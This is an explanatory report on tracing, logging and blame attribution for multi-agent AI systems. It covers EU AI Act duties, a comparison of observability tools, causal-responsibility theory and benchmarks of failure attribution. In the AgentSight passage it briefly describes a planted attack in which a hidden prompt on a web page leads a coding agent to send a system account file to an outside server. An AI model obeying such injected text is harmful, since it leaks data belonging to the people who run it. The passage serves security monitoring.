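The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of these practices for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only handles shop refunds would not normally count as high-risk.

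Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The article doesn't prescribe a trace format or require hash chains. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider (usually the developer) and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must each keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Anthropic's fourth incident took about seven months to discover, so a company that kept logs for only six months could lose the evidence of a similar one.

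Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

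Under this definition, an attempted attack that a human reviewer stops before it harms anyone would probably not count as a serious incident, even though the AISI case shows how much people can learn from a near miss.

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI. In August 2025 Ezell and colleagues pointed out that a draft code of practice asked these developers for a root-cause analysis, but the EU had not yet said how to conduct one.

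The general-purpose duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the 2024 text, most rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so a company should check the Act's current amended text.

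Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the refund system were high-risk, the engineer should stop the payments and save a copy of the memory store, the prompts and the settings before overwriting note N-77 with the correct rate.

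## How do current agent tracing tools compare?

Tracing tools collect data in different places, which largely determines what their records contain. Code inside the agent framework, the software used to build agents, can record which agent did what. A gateway that forwards requests to a model can record their full text, but often not which agent sent them or why. Operating-system-level software can record files and network connections that frameworks and gateways miss.

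Tools in different product categories can work in similar ways. LangSmith specialises in AI agents and Datadog monitors software of all kinds, but both mostly store and display spans sent by code inside the application. If that code misses something, neither product will have it.

### Inside the agent framework

AG2 is an open-source framework for building teams of agents. AG2's *Tracing Remote Agents* describes spans for each conversation, each agent's turn and each model call. When several agents share a chat, the trace also includes the model call used to pick the next agent, so an engineer can examine that call if the wrong agent handled a task.

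AG2 also adds `traceparent` to tasks that one agent sends another over A2A, which Siddharth and colleagues' system does not do. Both sides must run the tracing code, though.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has tracing on by default. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, it records model calls, tool calls, handoffs between agents, and guardrails, which are checks on an agent's inputs or outputs.

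OpenAI also runs agents on its own servers. OpenAI's *Tracing* shows a recording of one such run, in which a root agent started two subagents. The run took 97 seconds and produced 3 spans for agents, 11 for model responses and 10 for tool calls. The dashboard groups the responses and tool calls under the agent that made them, and its timeline shows that the subagents ran at overlapping times.

One of the tool calls went to an MCP server and took 87 milliseconds. Its span contains the arguments and the server's response, but nothing about how the server produced that response. The dashboard shows the response in the panel for the call and leaves the separate result panel empty, so an engineer who opens only the result panel might conclude that the tool returned nothing.

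OpenTelemetry leaves message text out by default, but some of these tools include it. The Agents SDK records the inputs and outputs of models and tools unless a developer turns this off, according to its source code on GitHub. The traces go to OpenAI by default, although developers can send them elsewhere, as Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* explains. Sentry, another monitoring vendor, describes a similar default for prompts, responses and tool results in *Data Privacy*. Having the text is convenient for investigators, but a team that expects OpenTelemetry's default could be storing customers' messages without realising it.

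### In a platform or monitoring product

LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize Phoenix, MLflow and Weights & Biases Weave concentrate on AI applications and typically also help developers score answers, manage prompts and build test sets. Datadog, Honeycomb, Grafana and Splunk started with ordinary software, so a company may already use one of them to monitor its databases and web servers. That existing monitoring helps if, for example, the policy agent's lookup failed because a database was overloaded.

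Products of both kinds can combine spans from different frameworks. In Splunk's example, an agent built with Microsoft's framework calls one built with Google's, and their spans form one trace because they share a trace ID. MLflow has a function that produces the `traceparent` header for a request to a remote agent.

Langfuse's *MCP Tracing* explains that an MCP client and server produce separate traces unless a developer links them by passing the trace context in `_meta`. Langfuse suggests that separate traces are useful when different teams run the client and the server. But they usually make failure attribution harder, because the mistake may be in the trace the engineer doesn't have open.

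The client's trace can be informative even without the server's. Datadog's *MCP Clients* shows developers how to record the server's name and version, the tools it offered, and each call's arguments and result. The list of tools shows whether an agent ignored the right tool or never had access to it.

### At a model gateway

A model gateway is a program that sits between agents and the models they use. It can record every model call that passes through it, as the gateway in TraceElephant did.

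The method also works for closed products. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) presents AgentSysBench, which measures where agents spend time and money. It traces open-source agents by adding code to them. For products such as Codex and Claude Code, where this was not possible, it uses proxies that forward model and tool calls, and hooks in the sandbox, the restricted environment in which an agent works. AgentSysBench converts the records from both kinds of agent to one format so that an engineer can compare them.

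Recording only model traffic would leave gaps. A gateway can record that a model requested a payment, but it records whether the payment happened only if the harness includes the result in a later request. It also can't distinguish two agents that use the same model through the same account unless each request carries the agent's name or a trace ID.

Some tools in this position can also reuse earlier answers. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of such tools, notes that Helicone combines tracing with cache management, which reduces waiting time. No model runs when a gateway returns a stored answer, so the log should mark such answers. Otherwise, an engineer might blame the model version in use that day for an answer from an older one.

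### In the operating system

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that framework tracing misses much of what happens after an agent runs a shell command. For example, the framework might record a successful "execute script" call while the script copies a password file.

AgentSight, an open-source tool, collects data from outside the agent using eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of the operating system. It copies the text an agent exchanges with its model, before encryption or after decryption. It also records when the agent, or any program the agent started, runs another program, opens a file or connects to another computer.

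AgentSight then matches these actions to the model's responses by checking whether the acting program descends from the agent's, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response, and whether a filename, address or command from the response appears in the action. These matches are inferences, so Zheng and colleagues go too far in saying that the signals "definitively establish" causal relationships. A script may act minutes after the response that started it, and several agents may be active within the same half-second.

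In one test of AgentSight, an agent was building a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read a system file that lists user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model read the merged events and rated an attack as highly likely. This is a good demonstration, but it doesn't measure how often the tool raises false alarms, because it covers only one planted attack. In another test, AgentSight monitored six coding agents and showed that some were waiting for files that others had locked. A trace of model calls would probably have shown only that they were slow.

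AgentSight's probes cover only the machines where they are installed, so it could not record what the payment company's agent did. It may also miss a message between two agents running inside one program, unless the text later appears in a model's input.

### Features in December 2026

The table compares six tools, using the vendors' documentation as of December 2026 and, for AgentSight, the 2025 paper. "Not stated" means the guide or paper doesn't make clear whether the tool has the feature.

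| Tool | Data model | OpenTelemetry | Joining processes and MCP | Text recorded by default | View of dependencies | Retention and hosting | Automatic diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | Conversations, agent turns, model calls | Output | A2A, through `traceparent` | Not stated | Call tree | Depends on the store, which the developer can run | Not stated |
| OpenAI hosted agents | Sessions, turns, spans | Output, by download | Records MCP calls and responses | Yes | Tree by agent, with a timeline | Retention not stated; OpenAI hosts | Not stated |
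| LangSmith | Traces made of runs | Input and output | `traceparent` | Depends on the sender | Tree of runs | 14 days, or up to 180; self-hosting for enterprise customers | Diagnoses recurring faults and proposes fixes |
| Langfuse | Traces, observations, scores | Input and output | MCP, through `_meta` | Depends on the sender | Agent graph | Configurable; anyone can self-host | Models score outputs |
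| Datadog | Spans for agents, models, tools and workflows | Input | Parent IDs; client side of MCP | Depends on the sender | Call tree, and data flow within one trace | 15 days, or up to 90; Datadog hosts | Gives outside agents tools for trace analysis |
| AgentSight | System events and model traffic | Not stated | Follows child programs on one machine | Yes | Process tree, with inferred links to model responses | Users run it themselves | A second model explains suspicious events |

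None of these sources describes restoring a run to a chosen step and continuing from there. The tools may still support this, because the feature usually depends on the framework that stores the agent's state, and vendors often document it separately. A trace alone is not enough to restore a run, since the memory and tools may have changed since then.

LangSmith has the most ambitious automatic diagnosis of the six. LangChain's *Trace with OpenTelemetry* covers the ordinary traces. A separate agent called Engine searches the traces on a schedule for recurring problems and, according to LangChain, for wrong answers that raise no error. For each problem, Engine proposes a cause and a code change, which a person must approve. It can also turn the inputs of failed runs into test cases.

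If staff keep dismissing one kind of issue, Engine gradually lowers its severity, though never below "low". This could backfire in the refund case, because staff would have been right to dismiss warnings about 20% refunds during the September sale, and Engine might then have given the same warning a low severity in November. LangChain gives no accuracy figure in its overview of Engine. Engine's coverage also depends on the budget, because it pauses when an organisation's spending reaches a limit, which is $750 a month by default.

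### Spans and details that disappear

A tracing tool can lose a span even if the agent's software recorded it correctly. LangSmith waits for a span's parent and discards the span if the parent never arrives. On self-hosted systems, it waits 12 hours by default. LangSmith returns no error, because it has already confirmed receipt.

Suppose the planner's team uses Datadog and the policy agent's team uses LangSmith. Span 2, the policy agent's lookup, has span 1 as its parent, but span 1 went to Datadog, so LangSmith would discard span 2 and probably the memory lookup beneath it, the only record that shows the outdated note. OpenTelemetry's standard software can fix this by sending every span to both products.

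According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry Instrumentation*, the company's product for agents drops spans that lack the attributes it uses to recognise AI operations, so an ordinary database span may appear only in the company's general tracing product. If a web request starts several agents, the agent product also creates a separate trace for each top-level AI span. Developers can regroup these traces by giving them the same conversation ID.

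Datadog's guide contradicts itself on whether the agent product drops attributes whose names don't begin with `gen_ai` or turns them into tags. A shop that relies on the refund number R-20418 should therefore test whether it can search for that number, or put it in the custom metadata field that the guide describes.

Conversion can also remove distinctions within a span. LangSmith stores the requested model and the responding model in the same field. Datadog's model field shows the responding model, or the requested model if the responding one is missing. Datadog also displays a status of Unset as `ok`, so an engineer can't tell whether anyone checked the result.

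Very long traces can exceed a product's limits. LangChain allows 25,000 runs (its word for spans) in one trace and rejects any more. It also limits how many events and how much data a customer can send each hour. An agent stuck in a loop is especially likely to reach these limits, so its trace may end before the part an investigator needs.

#### Retention

Finally, vendors delete old traces. LangSmith keeps them for 14 days unless the customer chooses a longer period or an automatic rule extends it. An automatic evaluator extends the period for the traces it scores, unless a developer turns this off. If nobody notices a wrong refund and no rule selects its trace, the trace could be deleted after two weeks.

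On 14 September 2026, LangChain lowered the maximum retention period for new traces in its LangSmith cloud service from 400 days to 180. LangChain's *Data purging for compliance* still gives the old maximum. The new limit is one to four days shorter than six calendar months, the minimum time the EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept. A company that relies on these traces as its legal record should export them or host LangSmith itself.

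Other vendors also keep traces for short periods by default. Datadog keeps traces from agents in live use for 15 days, or up to 90 depending on the plan (*Data Retention Periods*). Splunk's general tracing product keeps raw traces for 8 days, but traces that someone has opened can last up to 13 months.

Deleted traces usually can't be recovered. Even LangChain's support staff can't restore a trace deleted from LangSmith, according to the company's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?* Langfuse can't recover deleted data either, but it can regularly copy traces to the customer's own storage. Customers can also host Langfuse themselves under its open-source MIT licence and set their own rules.

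### The refund in Datadog and AgentSight

Suppose the shop paid the refund on 10 November and investigates it on 5 December. The shop pays for Datadog's 90-day retention and records message text, but the payment company shares nothing.

In Datadog, an engineer would find the shop's spans and the planner's call to the payment agent, all marked `ok`. The `read_memory` tool span would show the text of note N-77, "refund rate 20%", and the engineer would see the mistake by comparing it with the current policy. If the developers had added span links, Datadog's graph would also show the rate passing from the memory lookup to the planner and then to the payment request.

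The engineer would have more trouble finding out who wrote the note. A span link could point to trace `41d0…` of 2 September, but Datadog's graph covers one trace at a time, so it wouldn't draw that link. The trace would also have expired on 1 December. The engineer could still learn the note's age if the memory store had kept its date.

With AgentSight running on the shop's machines, the engineer would find the policy agent's model input, including the text of the note, and the model's answer of 20%. If the note was a file, the record would also show its name and when the agent opened it. It would show a connection to the payment company's server shortly after a model response that mentioned €80. The record would not contain the six named spans or the parent IDs that connect them, so the engineer would have to reconstruct the handoffs from the text and the timing.

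AgentSight might do better at tracing where the note came from. If the shop had kept its recordings since September, a search for the filename could find when the policy agent wrote the note. But AgentSight keeps only events from agents and the programs they start. If an employee had written the note by hand, the engineer would find a record of the agent reading it, but not of the employee writing it.

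AgentSight's second model would probably not flag the refund, because its instructions are to look for security threats and every action fitted the task.

### Overhead and diagnostic benefit

Nobody appears to have published independent measurements of overhead, lost spans or diagnostic benefit for LangSmith, Langfuse, Datadog or the other commercial products discussed here. The available overhead figures come from researchers who measured their own tools.

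*Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) reports that an OpenTelemetry tracer added 0.1% to the time agent requests took. The trace collector used less than 5% of one processor core on average and 2 gigabytes of memory. Such a small slowdown is plausible because model calls often take seconds and writing a span takes far less. Dapper's 16% was measured on web searches, which finish much faster.

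Storage may be the larger overhead. Traces in the XPerf study averaged 4.6 megabytes per request, and the largest was 27.46 megabytes. A million traces of that average size would take up 4.6 terabytes, about ten times the earlier estimate based on the benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues.

Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight on three tasks with Claude Code, running each three times with the tool and three times without:

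| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average increase was 2.9%, but the differences range from 0.3 to 4.4 seconds, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. Agents can take a different number of steps each time, so three runs are too few to separate the tool's effect from chance. Still, the result suggests that the overhead isn't large. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal claim "minimal overhead" for their own logging framework but report no measurement.

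A company can check whether a product loses spans before buying it. It could run a scripted task that produces a known number of spans, withhold one parent span, exceed one limit, and count the spans that arrive. Measuring how much the product helps engineers diagnose failures takes more effort. The company could plant faults in a test system, have some engineers look for them with the product and others with their existing logs, and compare the two groups' accuracy and speed.

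## What does it mean to blame one agent or one step?

A company that plants faults in a test system knows which component each failure should be traced to, but after a real failure there is no known correct answer to check against. Two engineers with complete records can still blame different components, because one may be asking which component caused the failure and the other which component was at fault.

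In the refund case, the payment agent was a cause of the overpayment, since the customer would not have received €80 if the agent had refused to pay. But it was hardly at fault, because its job was to pay approved refunds. Fault means falling short of a standard, such as an instruction, a contract or a company rule. A component can also be at fault without causing anything, like a verifier that skips its check on a refund that happens to be correct. In research on causation, responsibility is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how close the outcome came to depending on one event alone.

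### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark along with a definition that later studies adopted. They treat a run, τ, as a series of steps, with one agent acting at each step:

```
Z(τ)      = 1 if the run fails, 0 if it succeeds
τ(i,t)    = the run after correcting agent i's mistake at step t
Δ(i,t)    = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0, otherwise 0
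(i*, t*)  = the pair with Δ(i,t) = 1 and the smallest t
```

A mistake that agent i made at step t is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action, while leaving everything before it unchanged, would make the failed run succeed. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one gets the blame.

In the refund run, the policy agent mistakenly reported 20% at step 2. If it had reported 10%, the planner would have computed €40 and the shop would have paid the right amount, so this was a decisive error. The verifier's approval at step 4 was arguably another, since a rejection would also have prevented the overpayment. The rule still selects step 2 because it came first.

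The definition covers only the actions of agents within the run, so under it we can't blame the September run that wrote the note, or the harness that loaded the note without checking its age.

### What happens after the correction?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition assumes that the actions after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Under that assumption, correcting almost any early mistake makes the run succeed, even if the mistake made no difference to the original outcome.

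Suppose the planner had misspelled the customer's name at step 1, with no effect on the payment. If we correct the spelling and assume that every agent acts correctly from then on, the policy agent reports 10% and the customer receives €40. By the formula, the spelling mistake was therefore the decisive error.

The people who labelled Who&When looked for the most severe mistakes rather than applying the formula this literally. Zhang, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective, so the labels depend partly on judgement that the formula doesn't capture.

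The alternative is to correct one step and let the agents continue on their own. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know, but the answer is a probability. If ten steps remain and each has an independent 90% chance of going right, the corrected run succeeds only 35% of the time, so a single rerun would probably fail even though the correction was good.

Some failures have no decisive step, because a second mistake would have ruined the run anyway. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls these diffuse failures and excludes them from its analysis of first mistakes. It also describes runs that succeed despite a mistake because a later step makes up for it.

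People who label runs usually can't test either version of the definition because, as *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out, they have no perfect replacement for the faulty action and can't regenerate the rest of the run. That paper drops the requirement that one correction rescue the run, and accepts a set of faulty steps as the answer. *DCFA* (2026) keeps a single answer. If no single correction is enough, it chooses the one that would reduce the failure most. This works better for a refund, where the error can shrink from €40 to €20, than for a task that either succeeds or fails.

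*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls an error unrecoverable if the agent was not observed to recover from it. This is a more modest claim than saying that recovery was impossible, and an investigator can establish it from the trace.

### Blaming a check that missed the error

In TraceElephant, the benchmark with full records, Chen and colleagues blame the step that made success impossible, taking each component's job into account. In their example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should catch such errors misses it. They blame the verifier because the run could still have succeeded until then. Who&When's rule would normally blame the agent that invented the fact.

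In the refund case, the blame depends on what the verifier was asked to do. Its task was to check the arithmetic, which was correct. No later component was supposed to question the rate, so under Chen and colleagues' rule the blame falls on the policy agent at step 2, as it does under Who&When's. But if the verifier's prompt had included "confirm the rate against the current policy", the blame would move to step 4, even if every agent had produced the same outputs.

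This seems reasonable, since people judge a safety inspector by what the inspector was supposed to inspect. It also means an investigator needs to know each component's assigned role as well as what it did.

The formal version of the rule, under which failure is inevitable only when every feasible continuation of the run fails, doesn't mention roles. Read literally, it would move the blame to step 5, because the payment agent could still have rejected the €80 after the verifier approved it. The role-based version is more useful because it excludes rescues that no agent was responsible for making.

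### Causes and degrees of responsibility

Lawyers often use the "but-for" test: an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, shows where the test fails. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have started the fire. The forest would still have burned without the match, and it would still have burned without the lightning, so by the but-for test neither one caused the fire.

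Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl fixed this by allowing changes to other facts before applying the test. Roughly, event A is an actual cause of outcome B if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B both happened.
2. Under some change to other facts, B depends on A. With A left in place, B must still happen under that change, even after restoring any intermediate events to what really occurred.
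3. A includes nothing unnecessary, such as the arsonist sneezing while dropping the match.

If the lightning had not struck, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match was a cause. The lightning was a cause by the same reasoning.

The restriction in the second condition rules out potential causes that never took effect. Suppose two agents send the planner the same wrong rate, and the planner uses the first message and ignores the second. The definition counts only the first message as a cause of the overpayment, even though the second would have caused it if the first had not arrived. Halpern stresses that the model of the situation must include a fact that distinguishes the cause that took effect from the one that didn't. In practice, the log needs to show which message the planner used.

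In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern extend this definition to measure degrees of responsibility. An event that was not a cause has degree 0. A cause has degree 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on that event. If a candidate wins a vote 6 to 5, the outcome already depends on each supporter's vote, so k is 0 and each supporter has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other supporters must switch sides before the outcome depends on a given supporter's vote, so k is 5 and each supporter has responsibility 1/6.

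*AUDITA* (2026), which applies a later version of the Halpern–Pearl definition to multi-agent systems, notes that these degrees need not add up to one, so they are not shares of a total. Finding actual causes can also take a lot of computation, so the paper's software searches exhaustively only within limited slices of an incident.

### Dividing the blame into shares

If two companies want to split the cost of a failure, they need shares that add up to the whole. A common method is the Shapley value, which economists developed to divide the gains from cooperation. Imagine correcting the agents one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one correction turns the failure into a success. An agent's share is the fraction of orders in which its correction is the one that does so. For n agents the formula is:

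```
share(i) = sum over every group S without agent i of
           |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!  ×  [v(S and i) − v(S)]
```

Here |S| is the number of agents in the group, and v(S) is 1 if correcting everyone in S prevents the failure and 0 if it doesn't.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, argue for dividing a group's blame among its agents by the Shapley value because it is the only method that meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the group's total blame, renaming the agents must not change their shares, and an agent that contributes more to the blame of every group must not receive a smaller share.

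#### Two missed checks

Suppose the verifier and the payment agent were both told to compare the refund with the current policy, and neither did. If we take the wrong rate as given and consider only the two checks, either check would have stopped the payment, so each failure to check is a but-for cause. Nothing else has to change first, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. For the Shapley shares, the checks can be added in two orders, and the first one added prevents the failure. Each check comes first in one order, so each gets a share of 1/2.

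#### Two wrong sources

Now suppose that the stored note and an old help page independently give the rate as 20%, and that the planner uses the higher rate when its sources differ. Correcting one source leaves the refund at €80, so neither source is a but-for cause. Once one source is corrected, the outcome depends on the other, so k is 1 and each has responsibility 1/2. Whichever source is corrected first, correcting the second prevents the failure, so each again has a Shapley share of 1/2.

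| | Two missed checks | Two wrong sources |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | Both | Neither |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley share | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Corrections needed to prevent this failure | Either one | Both |

The Shapley shares are the same in both cases, but an engineer needs to know that one repair is enough in the first and not in the second. The degrees of responsibility show this difference, but they add up to 2 in the first case, so they can't be used as shares of the €40 loss.

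*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) identifies the same problem with testing one agent at a time. The method can assign a group more blame than the whole failure warrants, as with the two checks, or very little when several agents would have had to change together to prevent the failure, as with the two sources.

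#### Shares and fault

The two cases can also occur together, with both sources wrong and the verifier as the only check. Of the six possible orders of correction, the verifier's correction prevents the failure in the four where it doesn't come last, so its share is 2/3 and each source gets 1/6. The verifier's share is four times that of either source, even though the sources supplied the wrong rate, because Shapley shares measure how much each correction would have helped rather than how much each component was at fault.

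The shares also depend on which parties are listed. In the example with two missed checks, adding the policy agent as a third party would reduce each share from 1/2 to 1/3, because correcting any one of the three would have prevented the overpayment. Each would still have responsibility 1, but the smaller shares would give a company in a dispute an incentive to add other parties to the list.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found another drawback: an agent's Shapley share of the blame can rise when its behavior improves and the other agents' behavior stays the same. They propose a method that avoids this but leaves some of the blame unassigned. They also argue that an agent should not receive more blame just because the investigator is uncertain how it behaves. This is a good principle when one company shares its logs and another doesn't.

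*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values to assign blame among language-model agents. For this calculation, an investigator would need to know what happens after correcting each possible group of agents. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of agents, reaching 1,024 for ten agents.

There is also an objection to dividing blame at all. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who compares collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient has a share of its own. On this view, for some failures it is wrong to require that individual shares of blame add up to the total.

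### Expected roles and available information

The formulas must exclude components that could have helped but had no reason to. Halpern imagines a hospital with 100 doctors in which the doctor assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. The other 99 could also have treated the patient, but it would be odd to call them causes of his illness. Halpern solves this by considering only alternatives that are at least as normal as what happened. It would have been normal for the assigned doctor to treat the patient, but not for an unassigned one.

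This supports TraceElephant's role-based rule, and it explains why the payment agent's failure to question the rate seems unimportant. But someone has to decide what is normal, and Halpern acknowledges that a person could rule out any cause by choosing suitable norms. In a dispute, the shop might consider it normal for a payment company to query an unusual refund, while the payment company might not.

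Blame can also depend on what a component could have known when it acted. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given the information available. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

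For a language model, the available information is roughly the text in its context window plus anything it had instructions to look up. Suppose one in 20 stored notes is out of date and note N-77 had no date. The policy agent's answer has responsibility 1 for the overpayment but a degree of blame of only 0.05. If the text had included "September sale only", the degree of blame would be much higher.

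Investigators can also base blame on the information someone should have had. A doctor who doesn't know a drug's well-documented side effects may still deserve blame. Similarly, if the policy agent was told to check the policy page and didn't, the investigator should calculate its blame as if it had read the page. Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame leaves out intentions, so a high degree of blame is not a moral judgment.

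### How often do experts agree?

For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined the same runs. The paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs, 169 from Magentic-One and 120 from teams assembled by Captain-Agent. The experts, who had between five and more than ten years of relevant experience, judged every step. When they marked a step as contributing to the failure, they explained why and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours.

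Of the steps that at least one of the three experts marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases.

According to In and colleagues, a failure can have several valid explanations because there may be several good ways to do the task. In one of their examples, one expert expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks they can start by writing code. The first expert will blame the decision to write code, and the second will look for a later mistake. Both can give a coherent account of how the run should have gone, and more detailed logs would not settle which is right.

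This is convincing for some runs, but the figures don't show how many. An expert may also leave a step unmarked because they overlooked a mistake. The researchers deliberately gave no guidance on the correct strategy and let the experts mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disagreement may come from different standards.

Annotators seem to agree more when the question is narrower. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, two annotators looked only for the first mistaken step, and their agreement was 0.73 out of a possible 1. The comparison is rough because the runs and measures differ. People can also agree on which mistake came first without knowing whether it caused the failure.

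Discussion among annotators doesn't remove the problem either. The Who&When annotators discussed their uncertain cases until they reached a consensus. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, later reviewed 29 of those runs and considered the labels uncertain in 14. Some runs had more than one reason for uncertainty:

- In nine runs, the agents had tried several plans, and each attempt could have its own decisive error.
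- In five, the mistake involved coordination between agents. In one run, the orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

In the web-browsing example, both agents made a mistake, so a label that names only one of them leaves out part of the explanation.

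### Choosing where to start repairs

Even if several answers are valid, a team has to choose what to repair first. For this reason, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, so that the team starts with the ones everyone considers faulty. *AgentRx* (2026) has annotators list every failure in a run before they choose the earliest one from which the agent doesn't recover. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs a model to name a single critical step and to prefer the earliest when the candidates are similar.

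These conventions are useful as long as nobody mistakes the chosen step for the only cause. AgentRx's approach has the advantage of keeping the full list of failures, so an engineer can return to the others if the first repair doesn't work.

The best first repair may also depend little on which agent is most to blame. Correcting note N-77 would take a minute and stop further overpayments based on that note. Making the harness reject expired notes would take longer but would prevent similar failures with other notes. The shop can do both without deciding whether the policy agent or the verifier was more responsible.

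## How well can a model find the faulty step by reading the trace?

Finding the mistake in a failed run takes a person a long time. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 runs in the Who&When benchmark, or almost half an hour per run. Researchers have therefore tried giving the log to a language model and asking it which agent and step were at fault.

### The first results, on Who&When

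Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected these failures from 127 systems. 126 of the runs are short, with an average of 8.7 steps and a maximum of ten, and each comes from a different Captain-Agent team. The other 58 runs all come from Magentic-One and average about 52 steps, with a maximum of 130.

The experts divided the runs among themselves. For each run they named one agent and one step, gave a reason, and noted whether they were sure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The group settled these by discussion, then checked one another's work. The benchmark therefore has exactly one correct answer for each run, unlike MP-Bench.

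Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of reading a log:

- All at once: the model receives the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model receives one more step at a time, and the search stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step remains.

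GPT-4o identified the faulty agent most often when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy, but this method found the faulty step in only 8.7% of cases. It found the faulty step most often when it read the log step by step, with 14.2% accuracy, but this method identified the faulty agent in only 32% of cases. A model that reads the whole log can compare all the agents, but it has trouble picking out one step from a long text. A model that reads step by step may stop before it reaches the evidence that another agent was at fault.

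These figures are averages over short and long runs, both with and without the model being given the correct answer to the original question. A developer has that answer for a test question, but usually not for a customer's request. Having the answer helped a lot on the short runs, where step-by-step reading found 25.5% of the faulty steps with it and 15.3% without it.

Without the answer, the three methods found 13.5% to 16.6% of the faulty steps in the short runs, which is probably slightly better than chance. Zhang, Yin and colleagues put random guessing at 19.1%, but Naagarajan and Streif (2026) calculate 12.0% for the same runs in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. The lower figure fits better with the runs' average length of 8.7 steps.

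All three methods had a step accuracy close to zero in runs of 93 steps or more. Combining two methods raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs from 7.9% to 12.3%. GPT-4o first read the whole log to name an agent, then went through that agent's steps one at a time. This used about 149,000 tokens per run, compared with 17,000 for reading the log once.

### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better on the same runs. The table draws on *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Two earlier methods are CHIEF, which turns the log into a hierarchical graph of causes, and RAFFLES, which uses one model as a judge and others to check its reasoning. Each cell gives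 agent accuracy, then step accuracy.

| Method | Model | Correct answer supplied | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once (2025) | GPT-4o | No | 51.1% / 13.5% | 53.4% / 3.5% |
| All at once | Claude Opus 5 | No | 67.2% / 46.4% | 50.0% / 22.4% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 68.8% / 45.6% | 72.4% / 29.3% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | Claude Opus 5 | No | 71.2% / 55.2% | 63.8% / 29.3% |
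| CoLFA | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 68.3% / 54.8% | 62.1% / 29.3% |
| RAFFLES | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 65.1% / 47.6% | 62.1% / 36.2% |
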